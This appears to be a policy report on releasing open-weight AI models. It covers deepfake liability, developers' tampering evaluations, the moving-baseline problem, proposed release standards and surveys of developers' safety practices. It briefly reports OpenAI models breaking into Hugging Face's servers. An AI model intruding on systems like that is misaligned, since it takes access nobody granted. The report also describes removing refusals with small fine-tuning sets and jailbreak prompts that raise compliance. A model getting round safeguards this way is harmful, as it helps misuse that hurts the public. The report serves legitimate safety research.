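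The original developer has a better defence. It did not know about the teacher, and people use its model for many other things. Filtering the training data would have made the abuse harder, but the stranger could have supplied the missing images. How much blame the developer deserves depends on what it could reasonably have foreseen and how much the available precautions would have helped. People have warned about deepfakes since 2017, so a developer of image models can't plausibly say it did not expect this use. If it never tested how easily someone could fine-tune the model for this purpose, it also can't say much about how well its precautions would have worked.

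The hosting site was probably best placed to interrupt the abuse, because it held the file, could see whose name was on it and could remove it without affecting anyone's legitimate work. Checking every model before publication would be harder. Srikumar and colleagues warn that it could slow developers who upload frequent revisions, and might make a site legally more like a publisher than a neutral platform. A site can avoid much of that burden by acting quickly on complaints instead, but then the victim has to find the model first, and people may already have copies.

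If the student had used an online image service, its operator could have blocked his request or closed his account. Because he ran the model at home, the next company able to act was the social network, where a slow response lets more people see the images. Pawelec reports that in January 2024, people viewed sexual deepfakes of the singer Taylor Swift almost 50 million times before X removed them.

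Holding only the student responsible would require the teacher to identify him, and he may have posted anonymously. The law would also have to cover what he did. In January 2025, Pawelec wrote that one German offence that might apply covered spreading such pictures but not making them, and that it was unclear whether the offence covered synthetic pictures at all.

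## The view that open models need stricter checks before release

People who hold this view, including several open developers, think a developer should publish a model only after finding out what someone could do with it once its safeguards are gone. They mostly agree with the signatories of the July 2026 letter that open models are valuable.

After an open release, users can remove a model's safeguards, and the developer can't take the model back. Supporters of stricter checks therefore argue that developers should test a modified version of the model before releasing it. Testing only the original version shows how the model behaves for users who leave it unchanged, but not what others could do with it after modifying it.

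The AI safety organisation Concordia AI and Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, published *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, November 2026). It distinguishes four kinds of attacker: ordinary users with ready-made tools, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams, and groups with resources comparable to a model developer's. Ordinary users can download models that professional teams have modified. Tse and colleagues conclude that an ability that is acceptable in a closed model may be too dangerous in an open one.

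Developers still have to decide when a model is too dangerous to release. Almost any modified model can do some harm, so they need either a fixed limit or a baseline to compare the model with.

### Size and hidden danger

Testing modified versions matters more as models grow. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) compared models of different sizes from Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 families, with and without their refusals. As released, most of the Llama models complied with fewer than 5% of requests for help with biological weapons. Without refusals, they complied with up to 95%.

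The larger models also scored higher on multiple-choice questions about biology relevant to weapons. Guessing would earn 25%, while the smallest Llama model (1 billion weights) scored about 55% and the largest (405 billion) about 85%. Removing refusals barely changed these scores. The researchers multiplied accuracy by the share of requests answered to estimate how much dangerous help each model would give. For most released models the estimate stayed below 0.05 at every size, but for the versions with refusals removed it rose with size. For example, if both models answered 95% of requests, the estimate would be about 0.52 for the smallest and 0.81 for the largest.

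A developer who tested only the released versions would have seen little difference between a small model and one 400 times larger. Attackers also don't have to accept a worse model, because one way of removing refusals barely changed the quality of ordinary answers.

Both model families are old, and neither had safeguards designed to survive modification. The questions test knowledge rather than the ability to make a weapon, and Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate is too high if models answer dangerous requests less accurately than harmless questions. The pattern is still plausible for newer models, because it requires only that larger models know more and that users can remove the models' refusals.

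### OpenAI's gpt-oss

OpenAI postponed gpt-oss in July 2025 for more safety testing and released it on 5 August, according to Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*. In the tests, described in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's researchers simulated a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not train such a model from scratch. They trained the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, so that it almost never refused requests. They also trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology and another in hacking.

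They judged these versions against OpenAI's danger threshold, called High. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. They also compared gpt-oss with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below High, and with three open models: DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking.

On OpenAI's four main biology tests, the modified gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one and trailed it on the others. It was generally the strongest of the open models, though its lead was sometimes small enough to be due to chance. It was still worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. On four more tests that OpenAI ran with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, the modified model averaged about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's model.

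The hacking version also performed worse than o3, and no model completed an attack in simulated computer networks without hints. Less than a year later, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's servers, so those results no longer describe what leading models can do.

SecureBio, the evaluation group METR and the researcher Daniel Kang reviewed an early draft of the method and questioned the researchers for an hour. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the reviewers made 22 recommendations and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 marked highly urgent. One result was a new test using laboratory procedures that experts had carried out themselves and that were not available online.

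The reviewers advised on the method, but OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the modified versions did not reach the High threshold. OpenAI also decided that the release would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology, although Wallace and colleagues say it may have added a little. OpenAI then published the weights.

The comparison with other open models was uneven because OpenAI gave its own model extra training and web browsing but did not modify the others. An attacker could improve those too, so gpt-oss probably added less to what attackers could already do than the scores suggest. But Wallace and colleagues used limited training data and fairly simple tools, so a determined attacker might get more out of gpt-oss than they did.

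### Thinking Machines' Inkling

Thinking Machines, an American start-up, released Inkling and the smaller Inkling-Small in 2026. It explained its decision in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* on 31 July, a week after the open letter. Neither model was among the most capable, so the company mainly asked whether releasing them would add materially to the risk from existing open models. It also considered whether Inkling's ability to handle images and sound, or the ease of customising it, would make harmful abilities easier to use.

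The company's own tests covered weapons and hacking, requests for harmful content, and misuse of the model as an agent that operates other software. One set paired harmful requests with similar-looking harmless ones, in 17 languages and in text, images and audio. Such pairs can reveal whether a model refuses too much or too little.

Four outside organisations tested Inkling before release. Scale AI looked for general misuse, and Handshake AI examined how the model treated vulnerable users, including children and people at risk of suicide. FAR.AI, the group behind the Safety Gap Toolkit, tested the help Inkling gave with weapons and hacking. Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage by the model itself. None found that Inkling would meaningfully add to the risk from existing open models. Those that examined its safeguards did not find them meaningfully weaker than those of existing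 open models.

Thinking Machines also trained versions of both models to comply with harmful requests. It found that these versions gave no more help with weapons or hacking than existing open models, and concluded that release was unlikely to add material risk. But its account gives no scores and does not name the comparison models, so readers can't tell how close the results were or whether those models were safe to publish.

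For more capable models, the company proposes opening access in stages:

- a small group uses the model through a monitored service, so that defenders can find weaknesses and fix their systems
- vetted defenders fine-tune it on the company's servers, and vetted safety researchers study its internal activity
- the public uses it through a monitored service
- the company publishes the weights, if the evidence from earlier stages supports it

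A model could stop at any stage. Thinking Machines has a commercial interest in the middle stages because it sells a fine-tuning service called Tinker. Even so, fine-tuning on a company's servers gives users much of what they want from open weights, and the company can still cut off anyone who abuses it. The plan is less useful as a standard because Thinking Machines has not yet said what evidence would justify moving from one stage to the next. It also doesn't say that Inkling itself went through these stages.

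### Apertus 1.5

Apertus is a Swiss project led by the universities ETH Zurich and EPFL and the national supercomputing centre. In October 2026 it released version 1.5 in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights, along with its code and details of its training data. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), in *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners*, describe a manual review in which a single risk that was both likely and serious could block the release, however well the models did on everything else. The safety lead's recommendation informed the final decision.

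Reviewers tested each candidate in English, German, French, Italian and Serbian. For risks involving malicious users, they also tested versions without refusals, to measure the models' capabilities separately from their tendency to refuse.

For weapons, Xu and colleagues imagined a moderately skilled attacker working at home. Without refusals, the models produced realistic-looking recipes, but none was complete enough to follow and none added anything to what was already on the web. The scenario excluded biological and nuclear weapons, which require specialised equipment or materials that are hard to obtain. Xu and colleagues consider tests for such weapons important for the most advanced models but not a main concern for a medium-sized one like Apertus.

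The project also gave outside evaluators access to its models, including the versions without refusals. Spiez Laboratory, part of the Swiss civil protection office, examined whether the models could help with weapons, and the defence department's Cyber-Defence Campus examined overall risk. The security company Orange Cyberdefense Switzerland tested the models' hacking ability. It found them of limited use to attackers and much less useful than other common open models, partly because their output was too irregular for automated attacks.

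The team released Apertus despite some weaknesses. The models generally warned users about harmful health advice, but not in Serbian. The team accepted this because the models did better than other widely used open models. The team also noted that a version without refusals complied with requests about sexual abuse, including child sexual abuse, no more than similar modified models that people could already download. Apertus therefore had to pass an absolute test for weapons, but for some other harms it only had to be no worse than comparable models.

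Refusals gave limited protection even before anyone removed them. The smaller model complied with 1.3% of direct harmful requests in one benchmark, but with 31.5% when testers used prompts people had written to get around refusals. Xu and colleagues say the main defence against misuse is the models' limited ability, which will protect less if later versions become more capable.

The team published both models on Hugging Face, where users must agree to an acceptable-use policy before downloading. It keeps the detailed test criteria private because they could help attackers, but offers the review on request.

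OpenAI, Thinking Machines and the Apertus team all decided to publish their models. These cases show that developers can do serious checks, but not that a failed check would stop a company that badly wanted to release its model.

### The moving baseline

Thinking Machines judged Inkling mainly against models that were already public, and OpenAI and Apertus relied partly on the same comparison. This makes sense for a single release, but every release raises the baseline for the next one.

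Suppose experts have a 100-point test of how much a modified model helps someone make a weapon, and they consider 60 points dangerous. Suppose also that the best open model scores 40, and developers agree to publish a new model only if it scores no more than 5 points above the best one already available.

| Invented release | Best open model before | New model | Increase | Total increase from 40 |
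|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40 | 44 | 4 | 4 |
| Second | 44 | 48 | 4 | 8 |
| Third | 48 | 52 | 4 | 12 |
| Fourth | 52 | 56 | 4 | 16 |
| Fifth | 56 | 60 | 4 | 20 |

Even though every developer follows the rule, anyone can download a dangerous model after five releases. If the developers had kept measuring from 40, the second release would have failed. A fixed limit just below 60 would have stopped the fifth release.

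Small gains can also go undetected. In OpenAI's tests, the margins of error were sometimes several points wide, so a real gain of 4 points could look like no gain.

The open models that OpenAI used as a baseline for gpt-oss changed during testing. At first the company compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek's R1-0528. Then Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out, and OpenAI found them good enough that gpt-oss did not significantly advance what open models could do. The same model might have looked like a larger step a few weeks earlier. This kind of comparison also lets the least careful developer set the standard for everyone else, because a model counts as part of the baseline whether or not anyone tested it.

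Wallace and colleagues recognise the problem and urge developers to consider absolute risk too, as OpenAI did with its High threshold. But holding back a model that exceeds a fixed limit protects few people if other models above the limit are already public, and a limit that makes sense today may be too strict once defences improve. It is better to use both measures, and to raise the limit only when there is evidence that society can cope with more capable models, not because a rival has published one.

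### Proposals for common standards

Each of these developers chose its own tests and limit. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes shared rules under which a developer could release a model more openly by showing that it is safe. Most models would probably stay open. If a model exceeded the agreed limits but was valuable to science, only credentialed researchers could download it, much as UK Biobank restricts access to medical data. Other people could experiment with it in a protected environment without getting the weights.

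They want government AI safety institutes to develop the limits and tests with specialists in fields such as chemical weapons. Their proposal doesn't specify where the limits should be. They accept that some future models may never be safe enough to release openly.

The framework by Tse and colleagues is closer to something a developer could follow. It asks developers to consider what a modified model can do, who might misuse it, where people will use it, and how well society can withstand the harm. They then place the model in one of three zones:

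| Zone | Risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even from modified versions | Publish the weights, document the model and watch for reported problems |
| Yellow | Tolerable only with further precautions | Release in stages, or limit access to vetted users |
| Red | Unacceptable | Suspend the release |

Z.ai used a staged release for GLM-5.3 in 2026. Vetted security partners evaluated the model first, other users then got access through a hosted service, and the company published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

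Tse and colleagues also ask developers to review periodically how much risk has built up over successive releases, which directly addresses the moving baseline. But they also tie the amount of testing to how a model compares with the best closed models, and allow simplified evaluation for models well below that level. This brings the problem back, because as closed models improve, an open model could be well below them and still be more dangerous than anything available a year earlier.

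The framework also calls for an overall judgement instead of a separate test for each factor. This is sensible when the factors affect one another, but it could lead two careful developers to put the same model in different zones.

Developers plan for different attackers, which is part of the difficulty. OpenAI planned for someone with millions of dollars to spend, while the Apertus reviewers planned for someone making a weapon at home. Both found the risk acceptable, but only for the attacker they had considered. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) proposes that developers describe the attacker before they start testing, as medical researchers register a plan before a trial. The description would cover technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time.

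Such profiles would make results easier to compare and would stop developers from choosing a weaker attacker after seeing the scores. Developers would still have to decide which attackers to plan for. They should also consider that a person with little money may be using a model that a wealthier group has already modified. The Apertus team removed refusals but does not describe any extra training in dangerous subjects like that OpenAI gave gpt-oss.

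### Cost and competition

Most open developers could not afford OpenAI's tests. OpenAI needed computing power, as well as specialists to write questions and provide a human baseline. For one biology test alone, 12 people with doctorates and laboratory experience served as the comparison group. If every developer had to do this, volunteers and small research groups would stop publishing models, and large companies would control even more of AI.

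Supporters of stricter checks would answer that they are not asking for full checks on every modified model. Tse and colleagues limit their framework to models near the leading edge, and Özcan and colleagues expect many existing models to count as low-risk. A doctor who fine-tunes a Qwen model on medical questions would not have to repeat Alibaba's tests. Someone who trains a capable model on virology data might need to do more, because the new version could have abilities that the original developer never tested.

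A basic check also needs fairly little data and hardware. Dombrowski and colleagues removed refusals with only 51 training examples, and their free toolkit can modify models of up to about 300 billion weights on one server with eight high-end processors. Expert judgement is harder to get. The Apertus team got it partly from federal bodies, and other governments could offer the same help to small teams. But the Apertus team had a national supercomputer and well over 100 contributors, so its review doesn't prove that a small team could manage one.

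The harder objection is that a developer who waits may lose users to a less careful rival without making anyone safer. Özcan and colleagues point out that within weeks of gpt-oss's release, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open models of similar capability without presenting comparable evaluations. The deepfake developers made the same argument when they said someone else would build the technology anyway, but it can't excuse publishing a model that is ahead of its rivals.

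Delaying a release can also help when defenders can use the time. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. The company gave a small group of trusted organisations early access so that they could prepare. Thinking Machines cites this approach as a model for the first stage of an open release.

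Developers would lose less by delaying a release if most leading developers followed common standards. Z.ai helped write one such standard, which suggests that Chinese developers might follow them even while competing with American ones. So far, though, the proposed standards are voluntary, and one capable developer that ignores them can raise the baseline for everyone.

### Anthropic's position

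Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, doubts that open weights make safeguards easier to develop, and the evidence partly supports him. Thinking Machines argues that researchers know how shallow refusals are only because they could study open models directly. That is a real benefit, but finding a weakness in a safeguard does not by itself produce a better one. Perhaps the most promising durable safeguard is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that attackers have less knowledge to recover. EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute have worked on this with open models, but Anthropic has studied it too, which suggests the research does not depend entirely on open release.

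It is also unclear how well filtering training data works. Tse and colleagues report that models trained on filtered data resist harmful fine-tuning much better than models that developers try to fix after training. But OpenAI roughly halved several sets of biology data for gpt-oss and saw no clear effect on its biology scores, perhaps because the remaining half was enough. Users can also give a model the missing information, for example by letting it search the web.

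Anthropic sells access to closed models, so it benefits if customers distrust free ones. But its experience shows why keeping control of a model matters when tests are inconclusive. In February 2026, according to Zhang, the company said that even after extensive testing it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic could still offer the model and step in if misuse appeared, whereas a developer that had published the weights would have no way to step in.

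Better tests may not remove that uncertainty. David Krueger, a machine learning professor quoted by Zhang, told Canadian members of parliament the same month that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. If he is right, stricter checks will catch some models that nobody should publish, but releasing a model that passes will still carry a risk that the developer can't reverse.

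## What developers say they worry about and what they do about it

OpenAI, Thinking Machines and the Apertus team had money, specialists or a supercomputer to help them test their models. Most developers have none of these. In surveys they still rate safety as very important, but their practices vary widely. Much of the safety work comes late in a project, and developers test for a model's mistakes more often than for malicious use.

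### The AI Alliance's survey for 2024

Spisak, Greco and colleagues summarised 110 responses to an AI Alliance survey, the fullest early account of developers' concerns. The alliance then had more than 140 member organisations in 23 countries. On average, respondents rated their concern about safety in their applications at about 8 out of 10. Their main reasons were legal, followed by regulation and customer satisfaction, and some also felt pressure from competitors. Wherever they worked, the regulation they thought about most was the EU AI Act, which places duties on companies that provide AI models and systems.

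Two-thirds of respondents had not seen a use of AI that was too risky to deploy, which Spisak and colleagues present as a challenge to more alarming accounts. But up to a third had seen such a use, a fairly high share for people who mostly built chatbots, coding assistants and tools for summarising text.

The respondents' top request was better safety evaluations, because they did not trust existing benchmarks, the standard sets of test questions that developers use to score and compare models. Their next requests were automated red teaming, in which software generates the attacks, and better guardrails, such as filters on a model's inputs and outputs. They relied mainly on colleagues and on NIST, the US standards agency, for safety advice. When asked what the survey had left out, they mentioned autonomous agents and the trustworthiness of data and suppliers.

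Two-thirds of the 110 respondents had seen no use that was too risky. In a random sample of that size, the margin of error would be about 9 percentage points either way. This sample was not random, and the mix of respondents could have shifted the result by just as much. About half came from large companies, which made up only 19% of the membership. Suppose 80% of the large-company respondents had seen no use that was too risky, compared with 53% of everyone else. That would produce the published two-thirds, but the same answers would give about 58% if large companies made up 19% of the sample.

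A bigger problem is that the survey is better evidence about businesses that use AI than about open developers. Respondents used OpenAI's GPT models and Meta's Llama most, so many of them were customers of a closed developer. Companies that build chatbots on GPT never have to decide whether to publish the model's weights, and they rated safety as a concern for their own applications.

Meta and IBM led the work, and each offers a free safety tool: Llama Guard from Meta and Granite Guardian from IBM. Another contributor, HydroX AI, publishes safety rankings of models. All three benefit if developers want better tests and guardrails, which is a reason for caution. But researchers without such products to promote have since heard similar complaints about benchmarks.

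### What downstream developers worry about

Gao and colleagues asked downstream developers about "AI safety" in general, and they took it to mean problems with their own products, such as made-up answers, offensive replies and leaks of private data. If someone brought up carbon emissions or machines replacing humanity, the interviewer steered the conversation back to immediate technical harms. The study therefore can't show how much these developers worry about risks such as AI helping people with weapons.

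The study also includes very few open developers. The researchers contacted 667 Hugging Face users, interviewed 13 of them, and added five people from their own professional network. They discarded two of the 18 interviews because the answers were not useful. Both were with people from open-source projects, which left only one such person among the remaining 16. For the survey, they recruited 86 people with experience of building AI software through Prolific, a website that finds participants for research.

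The researchers then compared these answers with 874 cases in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near-harms involving AI. A case could fall into more than one category.

| Concern | Interviewees who raised it, out of 16 | Survey respondents who rated it very or extremely important | Share of recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, biased or inappropriate output | 13 | 78% | 32.4% |
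| Unreliable behaviour | 8 | 87% | 50.3% |
| Leaks of private data | 8 | 87% | 2.1% |
| Problems in fine-tuning data | 7 | 97% | 7.6% |
| Careless or unintended use | 6 | 81% | 30.9% |
| Malicious use | 5 | 87% | 27.7% |
| Problems in the original training data | 5 | 96% | 0.5% |
| Poor storage and handling of data | 4 | 84% | 3.1% |

The survey ratings are so high that they hardly distinguish one concern from another. Respondents could rate everything as important because they didn't have to choose between, for example, preventing misuse and finishing on time. The interviews are more revealing because people had to think of the problems themselves. Most brought up harmful output, but only five mentioned malicious use, which played a part in more than a quarter of the recorded incidents.

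Careless use was also common in the incidents, but survey respondents rated it the least important on average. In one typical case, an automated system dismissed employees without any human checking its decisions. Gao and colleagues conclude that developers pay too little attention to how people will use their software.

The comparison is limited because the database relies on what people outside a company can see. It will miss many faults in training data, even when they caused the visible failure. It also covers self-driving cars and other systems unlike those the participants built. The low figures therefore don't show that developers are wrong to worry about data problems. The figures for misuse are harder to dismiss, since people outside the company can often see misuse.

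### What they do at each stage

Developers did the least safety work when choosing a model. Five of the 16 interviewees had looked into a model's known weaknesses, and three had examined the data behind it. Three had considered who would use the software and what might be sensitive for them. One of these three asked which groups already faced discrimination, so that the team could look for bias against them. Developers can still switch models easily at this stage, so a little research could save them work later.

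Gao and colleagues consider early preparation the weakest part of the process, but their only evidence for this comes from interviews. Their survey didn't cover these early checks because fewer than half of the interviewees had mentioned them.

Developers did much more while building and testing. Fourteen of the 16 tested for failures, and 11 repeatedly adjusted their models or systems to reduce them. The tests varied widely. One person asked a model some randomly chosen questions and judged whether the answers seemed safe. Another scored answers automatically and sent the worst ones to human reviewers. A developer of speech recognition for children in rural areas worked with local organisations to collect recordings of the children's accents, then trained the model on them.

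In the survey, respondents rated how regularly they did each task on a scale from 1 (never) to 4 (a critical priority). Testing for problems with a model's own behaviour averaged 3.22, and testing for misuse averaged 2.94. The share who gave testing a low priority was 16% for model behaviour and 27% for misuse. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but most respondents still said they tested for misuse at least regularly.

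Developers did less after launch. Seven interviewees monitored their models' inputs and outputs. Collecting users' reports of failures scored lowest of all the practices in the survey, at 2.86, and about one respondent in eight never did it. Several developers who ran open-source projects said they released their software "as is" and rarely returned to the feedback. This omission is particularly serious for open developers, because user reports are one of the few ways they can learn that something has gone wrong.

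The participants reported these practices themselves, and people are more likely to exaggerate their safety work than to understate it. The incidents did not come from the participants' own products, so they aren't evidence that these developers' precautions failed. Gao and colleagues have good evidence that practice is uneven, but weaker evidence about how much harm results.

### Contributors to responsible-AI projects

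*Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications* (Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues, 2025) surveyed developers who might be expected to do better, the contributors to 85 GitHub projects that used specialised code libraries for responsible AI, such as tools that measure bias or protect personal data. The survey was emailed to 2,735 contributors between February and April 2024 and received 22 replies, a response rate of 0.8%. Of the 22 respondents, 13 were researchers. Only eight of the 22 felt familiar with the principles of responsible AI, and four did not know them at all.

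The researchers compared the principles that respondents said they implemented with the libraries in the projects' code:

| Principle | Projects that used a library for it | Respondents who said they implemented it |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency and explainability | 47 | 2 |
| Privacy | 26 | 3 |
| Fairness | 14 | 4 |
| Security and safety | 3 | 9 |

The library count is a narrow measure of how much developers act on security and safety, the principle that people named most often and appeared to act on least. Only two libraries counted towards it, Syft and TF Encrypted, and both protect data while a model is being trained or used. Neither tests whether a chatbot gives dangerous advice, so a developer who spent a month on red teaming without either library would not appear in the count. The 22 respondents may also have worked on different projects from those that lacked the libraries.

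A more convincing comparison uses only the respondents' own answers. Foalem and colleagues asked about logging, which means automatically recording what a system does so that someone can check it later. Of the 22 respondents, 21 agreed that logging for fairness was vital, and 18 agreed that logging how a system protects sensitive data was necessary. When asked which measurements they actually considered, documented or logged, 20 chose accuracy and similar measures of performance. One chose a measure of how well encryption performs, and nobody chose individual fairness, which is whether a model treats similar people alike.

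These were the same people, so differences between two samples can't explain the gap. The wording may explain part of it. Respondents had to say whether they agreed that something was "vital" or "necessary", and disagreeing is awkward when the subject is discrimination. One respondent, asked whether their logging supported responsible AI, said no because "the top-down commitment is missing".

Foalem and colleagues also studied what developers discuss unprompted, using a random sample of 382 reports and requests from a larger set of machine-learning projects on GitHub. Only 31 touched on any principle of responsible AI, and nine of those concerned security or safety. The model developers whom Linåker and colleagues interviewed about their motives likewise said little about safety. Most developers don't bring up safety themselves, though they seem to care about it when asked.

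### Surveys since 2024

Most of this evidence predates the capable agents of 2026, and newer surveys only partly fill the gap. In the closest one, Ajibode and colleagues asked 50 people who publish language models on Hugging Face about the risks of reusing other people's models, and each could pick three. Hidden bias, contaminated training data and performance below the developer's claims tied for first with 16 votes each. Eleven people chose security flaws in a model's weights or code.

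None of the 11 options in the published results was about someone using a model to cause harm, so respondents may have worried about that a great deal but had no way to say so. The question also concerned models that respondents took from others, whereas the debate about open release is mostly about what strangers will do with models that developers release.

Larger surveys focus on adoption. SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%* covers a survey, run with Mozilla, of 1,494 developers who were adding AI to their applications in May 2026. Those who used open models commonly had difficulty deploying and scaling them, keeping them up to date, and managing the machines and their cost. Mozilla reports that cost and privacy were the main reasons for choosing a model.

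Open Source For You, a trade publication, reported criticism that Mozilla's report played down the safety risks of models that anyone can download. Mozilla did warn that people approve up to 93% of AI agents' requests by default. A developer who counts on users to stop an agent from doing harm may therefore be relying on a check that users rarely perform.

McKinsey, the Mozilla Foundation and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation surveyed more than 700 technology leaders and senior developers in 41 countries for McKinsey's *Open source technology in the age of AI*, which examines how businesses adopt open-source AI. The survey covers users, whose concerns differ from those of publishers. A bank that adopts an open model has to consider its own security and legal exposure, while the model's publisher also has to consider people it has no contact with.

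OpenUK's *AI Openness Report July 2026* (2026) invited readers to take a half-hour survey that covered AI for the first time. OpenUK, a British group that promotes open technology, wanted to use the answers to estimate the economic value of open source, and anyone could respond, including students and people without a job. Even a large response would therefore be a poor guide to how model developers handle safety. OpenUK also notes that companies make most of the leading models, while individuals and volunteer communities build many of the agents and tools on GitHub. A survey of "open-source developers" can easily reach the people who build these tools but miss those who build the leading models.

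### Why developers can worry a lot and do little

One reason developers might not run safety tests is that they have little faith in them. In Gao and colleagues' survey, 85% agreed that the lack of suitable evaluations and benchmarks was a problem. The AI Alliance's results from a different group match this. One interviewee said there was "no metric to decide if the model is safe enough".

Developers have many free safety tools to choose from. Spisak and colleagues list 10 open-source guardrails and about a dozen projects for testing models. One of these projects, BenchBench, checks whether benchmarks agree with one another. But general tests may not suit a particular product. A company making a Portuguese-language chatbot for clinics, for example, learns little from a model's score on offensive questions in English. It needs to know whether the chatbot will recommend a dangerous dose, and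 may have to write its own test for that.

The distrust is partly justified. Apertus looked much safer when testers made harmful requests directly than when they tried to get around its refusals, so a developer who saw only the first result would have been far too confident. Developers therefore have good reason not to rely on a single score. Testing is still worthwhile, because even a crude test that proves little when passed can reveal a serious fault.

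Developers also say they lack the time, money and skill for safety work. In a survey by Gao and colleagues, more than 80% of respondents agreed that staff shortages were a problem, 86% that gaps in technical knowledge were, and 74% that a lack of money and time was. One interviewee had no safety specialist on their team, and another worked for a small company with a small budget. Safety work also competes with getting the software to run, which the SlashData results suggest is already hard with open models.

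Vague rules make this worse. One developer's instructions forbade any "untrusted third-party library" without defining "untrusted", so the team had to decide for itself. Clear rules can get people to do things they might otherwise put off. Company policy required one interviewee to encrypt datasets before moving them. Another interviewee, on a small team, had only a verbal agreement that devices holding sensitive data would stay in the office.

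These complaints are plausible, but blaming a lack of resources is easier than admitting that safety was not a priority. The survey can't show which explanation is right, because respondents agreed with almost every obstacle listed. Even the one with the least support, that preventing failures makes a model less accurate or slower, got 64% agreement. A better test would be to give some teams free expert help and see whether they test more than similar teams without it.

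The motives in the AI Alliance survey suggest another explanation. A company that worries mainly about being sued can reduce its legal exposure without making its product safer. One of Gao and colleagues' interviewees used disclaimers to avoid responsibility for failures. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues found that statements on Hugging Face about complying with the EU AI Act mostly concerned who was responsible, not how anyone had complied. *From Obligation to Specification* (2026) describes a similar gap among 15 survey respondents, who were not specifically open developers. They considered the Act highly important, but most of their organisations were in the early stages of preparing for it.

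Many developers assume that the company behind the original model has taken care of safety. Half of Gao and colleagues' interviewees relied on companies for this. An interviewee from an open-source project said that many people choose Meta's models and "don't really need to think too much about the ethical side". Of the 50 publishers in Ajibode and colleagues' survey, 30 checked the model they were building on by reading its tags or model card, and 24 went by the reputation of the organisation behind it. Only 12 audited the model or inspected its weights.

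Trusting a large company can be sensible. Meta can test Llama far more thoroughly than a volunteer can, and a volunteer who repeats that work has less time for risks specific to their own project. But Meta's results apply to the model it tested, not to versions that other people have fine-tuned. If a company builds a clinic's chatbot on one of those versions because it trusts Meta's name, patients may use a model whose current behaviour nobody has checked.

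Some publishers test their own versions once they hear of a problem. When Ajibode and colleagues asked what publishers would do if a model they had built on turned out to be biased or insecure, one said they would "run targeted evaluations on my model". This works only if someone further up the chain finds the problem and tells them. That reliance makes the original developer's testing especially valuable, because thousands of later models may depend on it.

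## Whether developers test for misuse after safeguards are removed

Most developers of popular open models don't report testing what their models can do after someone removes the safeguards. People who adapt those models often rely on the original developer's safety work, so a dangerous ability may go unnoticed until the model is on thousands of machines.

### What developers report

Casper and colleagues read the technical reports and model cards of ten language models, looking for safeguards that matter especially for open release. They used Hugging Face's download figures for 15 October 2025 to find the ten most-downloaded organisations that had released a general-purpose model that year, and reviewed the most popular model from each. They also reviewed six image and video generators that earlier studies had linked to deepfakes.

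The table gives the number of models whose documents mention each safeguard at all.

| Safeguard | Language models, out of 10 | Image and video models, out of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting training data for safety | 6 | 2 |
| Training the model to resist tampering | 0 | 0 |
| Tampering evaluation | 1 | 0 |
| Staged release | 0 | 0 |
| Ways of tracing copies | 0 | 0 |

The documents for four of the language models (DeepSeek-R1, GLM-4.5, LG's EXAONE Deep and the research model LLaDA-8B) mention none of the five. The documents for six models mention selecting data. IBM gave the subject its own section for Granite 3.3, while Alibaba and Google each wrote three sentences or fewer, for Qwen3 and Gemma 3. Some of these documents describe safety work late in training rather than removing dangerous material from the data for the first and largest round. Removing it before that round probably limits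 an attacker more, because a model gains most of its knowledge then.

The only tampering evaluation was OpenAI's for gpt-oss, which it reported in a separate paper. METR (2025) notes that the tests covered two of the three categories of danger OpenAI tracks, and that METR's own review did not consider whether OpenAI should release the weights.

Among the image and video models, only the reports for Black Forest Labs' FLUX and Alibaba's Wan2.x mention selecting data for safety, each in three sentences or fewer. The FLUX report describes a newer model than the ones in the deepfake studies. The reports for Tencent's HunyuanVideo, Lightricks' LTX-Video and two Stability AI models mention none of the five safeguards.

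This lack of reporting is harder to excuse for image models than for language models, because the misuse is already common. Casper and colleagues note that modified open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material, so developers of these models already know what attackers want. A developer could use an adult volunteer's photographs to measure how much extra training a stranger would need to make the model produce sexual images of that person, but none of the six reports describes such a test.

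The review measures what developers wrote, and Casper and colleagues say it is not a scorecard. It counts a few sentences about a weak filter as a mention but misses careful work that nobody wrote up. It also leaves out the separate filter models that Alibaba, IBM and Nvidia have published, because anyone running a model at home can choose not to use them. The zeros for staged release may understate how often developers did it. Casper and colleagues' discussion of staged release concentrates on technical methods, such as keeping part of a model on the developer's servers, and sets aside ordinary beta tests. Some of these developers may have given partners early access.

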